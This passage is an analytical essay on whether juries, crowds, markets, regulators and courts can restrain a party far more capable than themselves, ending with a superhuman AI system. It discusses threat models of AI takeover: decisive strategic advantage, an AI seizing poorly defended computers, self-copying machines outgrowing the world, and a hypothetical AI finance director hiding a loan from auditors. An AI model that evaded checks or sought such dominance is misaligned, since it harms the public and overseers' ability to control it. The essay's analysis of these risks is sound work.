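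Opposing experts allow a judge to be far less able than both parties, but only if the parties are roughly as able as each other. Somebody on the side that a fact would help must know the fact and see why it matters. A prosecutor who is far less able than the defendant will miss the facts that would have won the case. AI debate has the same requirement, which is why its designers set equally capable systems against each other.

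Evenly matched experts may still fail to correct a simple mistake. In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from multiplying the estimated chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, by itself, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has had one such death may be more likely to have another. The defence disputed the figure at trial and lost. The Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised it in 2001, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

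Judges have tried to make such mistakes rarer without becoming scientists themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested questions a judge could ask about an expert's method, including whether anyone had tested it, how often it gave wrong answers, and whether other experts accepted it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) adds that a novice can consider each expert's past record and financial interests.

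These signs work fairly well for human experts because many people practise each profession and most have a record of successes and failures. They would be less helpful for judging an expert far more capable than all the others. It would have no peers to review its work, and a good record on questions people could check might be weak evidence of its honesty on questions they couldn't.

### What a clever party can attack instead

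A party that wanted to defeat these checks would do better to exploit what the checkers left out than to hide its reasoning, which nobody is trying to follow. An exhaust test for nitrogen oxides will not detect a new poison, and nobody can write "this company has harmed no one" as a statement in Lean. No list of harms is complete in an open domain, so a check on listed harms may push a clever party towards unlisted ones.

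A measurement can also fail to capture what people care about, even when everyone agrees on the aim. From the early 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that some patients waited in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they came in. This took no great intelligence, and a cleverer party would presumably find less visible ways to meet a target without serving its purpose.

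Another approach is to interfere with the checker. In December 2014 the taxi company Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. An official tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides, but Uber had identified him as an inspector and its app showed him imaginary cars, as The New York Times revealed in 2017. Uber could do this without understanding transport law better than the city did, because it only had to know which customers were officials.

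The city could still enforce its refusal in other ways. It sued, and within weeks Uber suspended the service while officials wrote rules for it. Uber had staff in the city, drivers whom the police could stop, and a business it wanted to make legal. A refusal would have much less effect on a party with none of these.

People can prepare for some of these attacks before they face a cleverer opponent. Experts have to examine a proof checker carefully when it is written, but afterwards it can check any number of proofs, however capable the prover. Likewise, a legislature can decide at leisure that silence means refusal. Preparing a list of everything worth measuring is harder, because a clever party can keep finding ways to do harm that were not possible when the list was written.

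## Institutions as many minds against one

An agency can check a firm whose best people are cleverer than anyone on the agency's staff, provided that the staff can do together what none of them could do alone. The argument from parity allows for this, since it requires only that the checkers have enough ability collectively. But only some kinds of thinking add up across people. A thousand people can carry far more than one person can, but they cannot jump higher than the best jumper among them, and some intellectual tasks are similarly limited by the ability of the best individual.

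### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Arbital's entry on corporations contrasts designing an airliner, which engineers can divide among themselves, with playing the board game Go, where players cannot each choose part of a move. Its example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could pick its strongest employee to play, but it would not do much better than that employee would alone, so it would lose to the world champion.

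Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. People can pool their forecasts in a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, but nobody knows a comparable way to pool strategic judgement. The entry cites no studies to support this. AISafety.info, an introductory website, similarly guesses that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity. But once Einstein had published the theory, other physicists could learn it and astronomers could test it.

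If a problem can't be split, a group can ask everyone for a solution and use the best one. Suppose the quality of people's proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten proposals will score about 65 on average, the best of a thousand about 82, and the best of a million about 99. Asking all eight billion people would raise the score only to about 114, which is still below a mind whose ordinary proposals scored 120. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people's ideas are independent and that the group can tell which proposal is best.

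Detection is easy to divide among many people. Auditors can split up a company's records, and only one of them has to notice something wrong. If each of 200 analysts has an independent 2% chance of detecting a scheme, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But if none of them is capable of detecting it, the group's chance is zero. The analyst who notices must also persuade the others, which Markopolos could not do in the Madoff case.

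Rule-writing is harder to divide among many people. Hundreds of people can search a draft for loopholes, but a new definition that closes one loophole may open another elsewhere, so somebody has to keep much of the rulebook in mind at once. Litigation can be divided only in part. A hundred lawyers can split up the reading of a million e-mails, but not the decision about which argument to build the case on or what to ask next in a cross-examination.

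*The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups may do worse than small ones on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. The study did not concern law, but choosing a legal strategy seems to be such a problem.

Organisations have some advantages that don't depend on combining people's intelligence. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations are intelligent agents in their own right, which store memories in files and can outlast any member. He thinks they lack imagination, which Steve Jobs supplied at Apple. Yet Apple's directors pushed Jobs out in 1985. They could do this without matching his gifts because they could outvote him under rules that everyone at the company recognised.

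### When a majority beats its members

Juries, panels of judges and regulatory commissions often decide by voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty and innocent. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is more than half, and that the voters' errors are independent.

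Suppose each of three judges is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Larger panels do better still, but the same arithmetic works against voters who are usually wrong:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
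|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A clever party can make a panel of 101 people almost always wrong by reducing each member's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, so it does not have to deceive them all. People can be right less than half the time even when little is done to mislead them, as the human judges in the AI debate experiments were before they read a debate.

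Independence is even harder to achieve than competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If a forged bank statement deceives one auditor, it will probably deceive others with the same training.

Suppose the evidence is fair in 80% of cases, and each juror is then right 70% of the time. In the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each juror is right 60% of the time. But a very large jury will be right in nearly all the fair cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80%, not 100%. Adding jurors cannot raise it further, because they would all see the same misleading evidence.

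Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic version of the theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. It assumes that voters face cases they tend to get right at least as often as cases they tend to get wrong. That is reasonable when the evidence arises naturally, but a dishonest party may be able to choose what the jury sees. If the evidence in the example misled people in 70% of cases, a single juror would be right 35% of the time and a very large jury only about 30%.

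### Ten random solvers against the ten best

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group can gain more from having varied members than from having able ones. They simulated simple computer programs searching for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each program had three different step sizes between 1 and 20, used in a set order, which made 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible programs. A program checked the value one step ahead, using each step size in turn, moved there if the value was higher, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. A team of ten programs chosen at random beat a team of the ten that did best alone.

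*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a later study of the model, explains why. The best programs tend to use similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places. A random group explores in more directions, so when one program gets stuck, another may be able to continue. The group has this advantage only if the problem has enough misleading peaks and there are enough different search methods to draw from.

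Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page summarised as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that no program always succeeds alone, that some program can improve on any answer short of the best, and that extra copies of a program add nothing. Thompson illustrates the proof with six programs. Fifty random picks from the six will probably include all of them, and together the six always find the best answer. Ten thousand picks will probably include at least fifty copies of the best program, so the "best fifty" are all the same program, which sometimes fails. She points out that an employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant, and that ten people painting a house would be unlikely to all paint the same wall.

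Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result. But when she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. Her criticism rules out using the theorem as a guide to hiring, but it is still true that a team of similar experts may all get stuck in the same place. A tax authority might therefore benefit from hiring a former accountant and a programmer as well as another tax lawyer.

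*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, but ability matters more when they solve hard technical or mathematical problems. Each of Hong and Page's programs can also immediately test whether a new value is higher than the old one, which real checkers may be unable to do. Regulators can pass a problem from one person to the next only if they recognise an improvement when somebody finds it.

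### Crowds and teams against champions

Chess and Go players have tested directly whether many minds can beat one stronger mind. In June 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov began an online game against "the World". The two sides alternated, with one move played each day. Anyone could vote on the World's moves, and about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries did so at some point. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

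Far fewer people shaped the moves than voted on them. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report about 5,000 votes per move and say that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the moves recommended by four young coaches. On the game's bulletin board, a core of 10 to 20 people regularly analysed the game. One of the coaches, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected ideas from amateurs and grandmasters and published them as a branching list of possible moves and replies. The voters took her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

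Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, argues that this coordination made the team stronger than any of its members. He cites an earlier game in which the former champion Anatoly Karpov crushed a much less coordinated crowd. The slow pace also helped. A correspondence player who commented on Nielsen's essay pointed out that with a day for each move, weaker players can look up openings in books and try out moves on a real board. Kasparov's great advantage in calculating quickly in his head then matters less. Institutions can benefit from slowness in the same way when they can make the other side wait.

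After 50 moves the World could still have drawn. On the 51st the voters narrowly rejected the bulletin board's preferred move, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft, which hosted the game, said this was impossible, so one participant single-handedly cast 5% of the votes on a later move to show that it was possible. The World made its decisive mistake on move 54, when Krush recommended the losing move and another coach, Étienne Bacrot, recommended one that would have saved the game. The voters had no reliable way to tell which coach was right, so they followed Krush, who usually had been.

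Kasparov had help from other players and a computer. He also read the World team's discussions on the public bulletin board. Regulators give clever firms a similar advantage when they publish draft rules for comment.

In 2025 a crowd did better against Magnus Carlsen. More than 143,000 people signed up to play him on the website Chess.com. They voted on each move, and each side had 24 hours per move. The game used a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings much less useful. Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen, according to LatestLY, but the crowd forced a draw by repeating the position after 32 moves.

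The 143,000 players who drew with Magnus Carlsen had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes in six weeks, reports TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. That is about 16,000 votes a move, so most of the players did not vote on a typical move. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and a better move won by only 700 votes. Nobody could watch so many players for a day at a time, and some may have consulted chess programs much stronger than Carlsen. A year earlier, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of about 70,000, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. A well-advised crowd can therefore sometimes draw with a champion, but crowds don't do so reliably.

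In both chess games the gap in skill was limited. Several grandmasters helped the World in 1999, and Kasparov was rated only a few hundred Elo points above the best of them. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, was much further ahead of its opponents. On 26 May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it played a team of five top Chinese professionals, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. They could talk during the game and had a separate board for trying out moves, according to the American Go Association. AlphaGo won after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* reports that the five players, all world champions, never had a chance and that playing as a team may have put them under more pressure. Chen said the format needed a lot of coordination (Google, 2017).

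One game against AlphaGo can't show how much the five players gained by consulting, or how five hundred players with a month for each move would have done. But the result is consistent with a team choosing the best move that any member proposes. Five excellent players would have slightly better moves to choose from than one would, and AlphaGo's lead was larger than that improvement.

Board games are an unusually hard test for a group, because it must find a good move every turn and one bad choice can lose the game. A regulator watching for fraud may need only one good idea in a year. In another way the games are too easy a test, since both sides can see every piece, while a regulator may have to find money hidden in offshore accounts.

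### Two years of review and 60 hours of search

A case from 2026 tested a real institution on a task much more like detection. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new digital signature schemes that would be secure even against quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. NIST publishes the candidate schemes so that anyone can look for flaws before people rely on them.

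One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The search cost about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in *lattices*, the regular grids of points that HAWK is based on.

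Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody had established whether finding one was feasible until Mythos did it. The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security, and HAWK would lose much of its appeal. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical.

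Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed it worked. So copies of one model did not all get stuck in the same place, unlike the copies in Hong and Page's theorem.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. They helped verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026), and withdrew the scheme after Anthropic published the attack in July. The attack was fairly easy to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. In the same project, Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. That attack needs far too much data for anyone to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

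The HAWK case shows that a whole profession can miss a flaw that its members can understand once they see it, but not that they were incapable of finding it. The reviewers had other work and other candidates to examine, and a few of them might have found the symmetry if they had spent as much effort on it as Mythos did. Human researchers have also made such discoveries late, as when they broke SIKE, a candidate for an earlier NIST standard, in an hour on a laptop after years of review. But HAWK was probably not an isolated success for AI. The Hacker News also reports that researchers tested five models on a new set of code-breaking problems, and each broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

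Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), written for the security company Entrust, argues that the review process worked, because it exposed the flaw before anyone depended on the signature scheme. That is true, but the reviewers learned of the flaw only because Anthropic told them. Someone who wanted to forge signatures would have kept quiet until HAWK was in use.

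## Competition when one rival outclasses all the others

A market also sets many people against one firm, but they don't have to agree on a plan, as the crowds that played chess against Kasparov and Carlsen did with coaches and a vote. Customers who dislike a furniture company's prices can each decide not to buy without consulting anybody, and together they can discipline the company without intending to.

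### What customers, rivals and lenders need to be able to do

Customers can punish a firm by leaving if they can tell they are getting a bad deal and have somewhere better to go. Lenders can refuse to lend on mere suspicion, but this hurts only a firm that needs to borrow, and a very profitable firm may not need to.

Rivals need much more ability, since they have to come close to matching the existing firm. New entrants must also expect to survive if that firm cuts its prices when they arrive.

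Suppose the furniture company can make a chair for €60 and its best rival can make the same chair for €100. If the company charges more than €100, the rival can take its customers, so it charges €99 and keeps €39. If it then learns to make the chair for €10, it can still charge €99 and keep €89. The rival's cost limits the price, so the company keeps most of the benefit of any further cut in its own costs.

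Customers are still no worse off than they would be without the leader, as long as the rival stays ready to make chairs. But the rival sells nothing when the leader charges €99. Once the rival closes its factory, the leader can charge as much as customers will pay until someone opens another. Competition therefore weakens as the gap widens, but it fails completely only if the other firms leave the market.

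### Trading with people who know more

Traders in financial markets have long faced people who know more than they do. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, analysed how a dealer should set prices when some customers are better informed than the dealer. They add that the "informed" traders may instead be better at interpreting public information, so the model can cover a gap in ability as well as in knowledge.

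In a simple version, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A share m of traders know which. The rest buy or sell at random, and the dealer can't tell the two groups apart. If the asset is worth 100, all the informed traders and half the others want to buy, so the chance that the next customer buys is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, only half the uninformed traders want to buy, so the chance is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, a purchase therefore raises the probability that the asset is worth 100 from 1/2 to (1 + m)/2.

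A dealer who faces competition and only breaks even will sell at the average value of the asset given a purchase, and buy at its average value given a sale:

ask = 50(1 + m), bid = 50(1 − m).

The difference between the two prices, called the *spread*, is 100m.

| Share of informed traders | Ask | Bid | Average gain of an informed trader | Average loss of an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
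| 10% | 55 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

Uninformed traders cover all the dealer's losses to informed ones. In this version, the uninformed have to trade whatever the price, so the market stays open even with a spread of 90.

Most people can choose whether to trade, though. Suppose every uninformed trader would accept an average loss of up to 20, perhaps because they need cash for a house. Their average loss is 50m, where m is the share of traders who are informed, so they will stay away once that share exceeds 40%. Then only informed traders are left. The dealer would lose money to all of them at any price between 0 and 100, so the market closes. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because trades were how the information became public.

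The uninformed traders have protected themselves without learning anything about the asset, just as a buyer can refuse a bundle of loans that might be rigged. But this protection only works if somebody knows roughly how many informed traders there are. If the dealer believes their share is m′ when it is m, the dealer loses an average of 50(m − m′) per trade. A dealer who expects 10% informed traders and meets 50% loses an average of 20 per trade. People also have to be able to do without the trade. A hospital cannot stop buying a drug that only one firm makes as easily as an investor can ignore an obscure security.

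In the model, an informed trader's advantage also shrinks as trades reveal what they know. If 10% of traders are informed, the dealer first asks 55, then raises the price to about 60 after one purchase. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that when there are few informed traders, doubling their share roughly doubles the opening spread but cuts the time before prices reveal nearly everything to about a quarter. This limits what anyone can earn from a single secret, but it would be less of a limit on someone who kept finding new ones.

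### Why Medallion did not buy the world

The Medallion fund has come closer than any other investor to outclassing all its rivals for decades. Its founder, the mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons, avoided Wall Street veterans and hired scientists to find patterns in prices. *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that the fund earned almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023. Many competitors tried to copy it and failed. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 with no losing year, a record unlike any that the finance professor who studied it had seen.

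At 40% a year, $10 billion would grow in about 32 years to roughly all household wealth in the world. But Simons believed Medallion's methods would stop working if the fund became too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. He also paid out the profits every year, which kept the fund at around $10 billion.

Large trades work against the trader, because buying pushes the price up before the buyer has finished, as it does in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Suppose a fund's yearly return starts at 80% and falls by four percentage points for every billion dollars it invests. With K billion dollars, its profit in billions is

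K × (0.80 − 0.04K).

Suppose a fund makes a profit of $4 billion when it is worth $10 billion, $3 billion when it is worth $15 billion, and nothing when it is worth $20 billion. These invented figures show how a fund that no rival can beat can still have no reason to grow.

So other traders limited Medallion without matching it or understanding what it did. Its advantage was narrow. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the funds its firm sold to the public had double-digit losses. Simons said the SEC studied the firm after Madoff's fraud came to light and found nothing wrong.

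But this kind of limit applies to each opportunity separately. A system that found a thousand unrelated opportunities as good as the one in the example could earn $4 trillion a year from them. A system that also ran factories and laboratories could make money without taking it from other traders, so they could not stop it by trading less.

### Superstar firms

Economists use the term *superstar firms* for companies that are much more productive than their rivals and take a growing share of sales. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that American sales became more concentrated in the largest firms between 1982 and 2012 in all six broad sectors it covered. In the average retail industry, the top four firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to about 30%.

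*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average American firm's price was 21% above the cost of making one more unit in 1980 and 61% above it in 2016. Most of the increase came from firms whose prices were already the furthest above cost. Other economists dispute the size of the increase, which depends heavily on which expenses count as costs of production. Still, the pattern resembles the chair example, in which the leader keeps most of the benefit of its lead.

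Even the most dominant firms have usually lost ground eventually. Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil around 1880. By 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up, its share had fallen to about 65%, partly because rivals had grown up around new oilfields in Texas. Nokia sold about 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2008, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft.

Firms like these find it hard to keep a lead because their ability lies in their employees, who can leave. In 1957 eight scientists left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, and founded a rival, Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them later left Fairchild to found Intel. Rivals can also hire people about as clever as the leader's staff. A superhuman system that did its work with copies of itself would have no employees to lose, and rivals could not hire its equal unless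 someone else had built one.

### What comparative advantage promises

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a superhuman system can design 1,000 circuits or repair 100 cooling fans, while a person can design one circuit or repair one fan. To repair a fan, the system gives up designing ten circuits, but the person gives up only one. If the system trades five circuits for a repaired fan, it ends up five circuits ahead and the person ends up four ahead. The person has a *comparative advantage* in repairing fans, meaning that they give up less other work for each repair than the system does.

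People would not necessarily become economically useless as soon as machines surpassed them at every task. That would depend on how valuable the machines' time was. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of it could earn €1,000 elsewhere, employers might pay people very well to do work that would otherwise use it up.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a company can, for €2 an hour, build and run another machine that repairs fans as well as a person does. It will not pay a person more than €2 an hour for the same work, even if the person needs €8 an hour for food and rent. Ricardo imagined countries that could not manufacture more workers when wages rose, whereas an AI company could. After the tractor arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work often no longer paid for their feed. The United States had about 26 million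 horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. People, unlike horses, can own shares in the machines or vote for a pension, but that protection comes from property and politics rather than from comparative advantage.

Ricardo also compared trading only with not trading, and left out stealing. Let T be what a stronger party would gain from continued trade, V the value of what the weaker party owns, and C the cost of seizing it, including any punishment. A stronger party that cares only about gain will prefer trade when

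T > V − C.

Suppose a stronger party would gain 5 from trading with a weaker one and 100 from seizing its property. Seizure is then more profitable than trade if the stronger party would lose less than 95 by attempting it. That loss depends mostly on courts, police and allies, so gains from trade cannot replace the checks that deter theft. Europeans bought furs from the native peoples of North America for generations, and settlers took the land anyway. Some legal scholars propose giving AI systems property so that they would also have something to lose.

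### Could one developer pull away from the rest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". No competitor could discipline a party in that position. In blog posts from 2008, later published as a book, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about whether a small AI project could get that far ahead.

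In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to invent better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that it would have done much better even if it had seen modern software in advance. He thinks most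 tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few brilliant ideas.

Yudkowsky asked why the first human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. His answer relies partly on *recursivity*, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. A better computer mouse makes an inventor slightly more productive, but a system that improved its own intelligence would be a better inventor at every later step. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with tools do.

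Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that determine how far ahead the best competitor will be. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, if each win makes the next one easier, or if the winner can easily seize valuable resources. Yudkowsky's example of the last was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs. The lead will be smaller if competitors need one another's products or can copy one another's ideas. Hanson thinks that farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

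Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. If machines could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and larger economies might grow faster. A simple formula for this is

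Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the speed. Suppose two countries that don't trade begin with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6,000.

| Time | Output of the larger country | Output of the smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 80 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 98 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% |

The smaller country never gets poorer, but it becomes almost irrelevant. The formula gives infinite output at time 100, so it could apply only until resources or technology ran out. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

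Countries could protect themselves by refusing to trade with the leader only if their combined economies were larger than the leader's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To withstand such a refusal, a leader would therefore need more than half of the world economy. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be costly, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone, but a fast-growing leader might recover quickly.

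Forethought thinks a much stronger objection is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. The Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods, and even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model gave competitors useful clues. Most factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would have good reason to help foreign manufacturers build the new machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

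A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would soon get much harder. Once AI systems did all the research, no human would know the important secrets, so none could leak them or steal them from the inside. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a serious reply to Hanson's point about leaks, because knowledge has so far spread largely through people.

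A single company would find it harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At Forethought's original estimate of about a year per doubling, the same growth would take nine years, probably long enough for rivals to catch up. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if software first improved far beyond human level. The company would also have to prevent its government from intervening, which is more a legal check than a market one.

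### The leading developers in late 2026

So far no AI developer has pulled away. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a month earlier the top five models scored between 166 and 169 on the index, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each made at least one of them.

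Which company leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first in a test of economically valuable work but was weak at software engineering. A customer unhappy with one company can therefore usually find a rival that is about as good.

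Companies also compete with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The gap differs by field, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

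These models limit what the leaders can charge, as a close second-best producer does in the chair market. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on another index and cost 30% as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread fear that capable open models at a fraction of the price would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins.

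But these comparisons cover only publicly available models. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the 722 mathematics manuscripts it published in October, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Customers and rivals cannot easily respond to a lead they don't know about. A company that used its best model privately to build the next one would also be following part of UberTool's plan.

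The capability gap is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lag, so a lag of a few months is small only while progress is fairly slow. Mozilla reports that open models have trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, or about four months, which implies a pace of two points a month. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 80 points. Followers might catch up sooner if they could use strong AI in their own research, but that would be harder if the leader stopped releasing the models they learn from.

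## How a superhuman system would stand before regulators, auditors and courts

If one company's AI system pulled far ahead of all its rivals, customers and competitors could do little to restrain it, so more would depend on the law. Suppose the furniture company replaces its finance director with a superhuman system and tells it to keep the share price up. Like the director, the system borrows €50 million and leaves the loan out of the accounts. Before the law can restrain anyone, somebody still has to write a rule, detect the breach, prove it, impose a sanction and enforce it.

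Today the law would apply to the company and its managers, because an AI system is not a legal person. That works well enough while the managers control the system, since they have money to lose and can switch it off. But if they understand the system no better than the auditor does, a penalty can only lead them to stop using it, because they wouldn't know how to correct its behavior.

### Rules written for people

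Many legal rules refer to human minds. A court decides whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Kolt describes two ways to adapt such rules. Lawmakers could write new standards for software, such as a "reasonable robot" standard, or they could require AI systems to avoid anything that would be illegal for a human. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI already use wording similar to the second option, referring to models doing things that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

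Neither approach deals with harm that no human could cause. Kolt imagines billions of AI agents rapidly making small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. If a million copies of a system each cancelled one order on the same morning, the cancellations might all be lawful and still bankrupt the suppliers.

A radical cognitive gap makes lists of forbidden acts less useful, because the system will find more acts that nobody listed. It has much less effect on rules that don't depend on foreseeing particular acts. For example, a rule that companies must report every agreement under which they might later have to pay money would cover the €50 million loan, whatever form the system gave it, but somebody would still have to find the agreement.

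### Speed, and copies instead of accomplices

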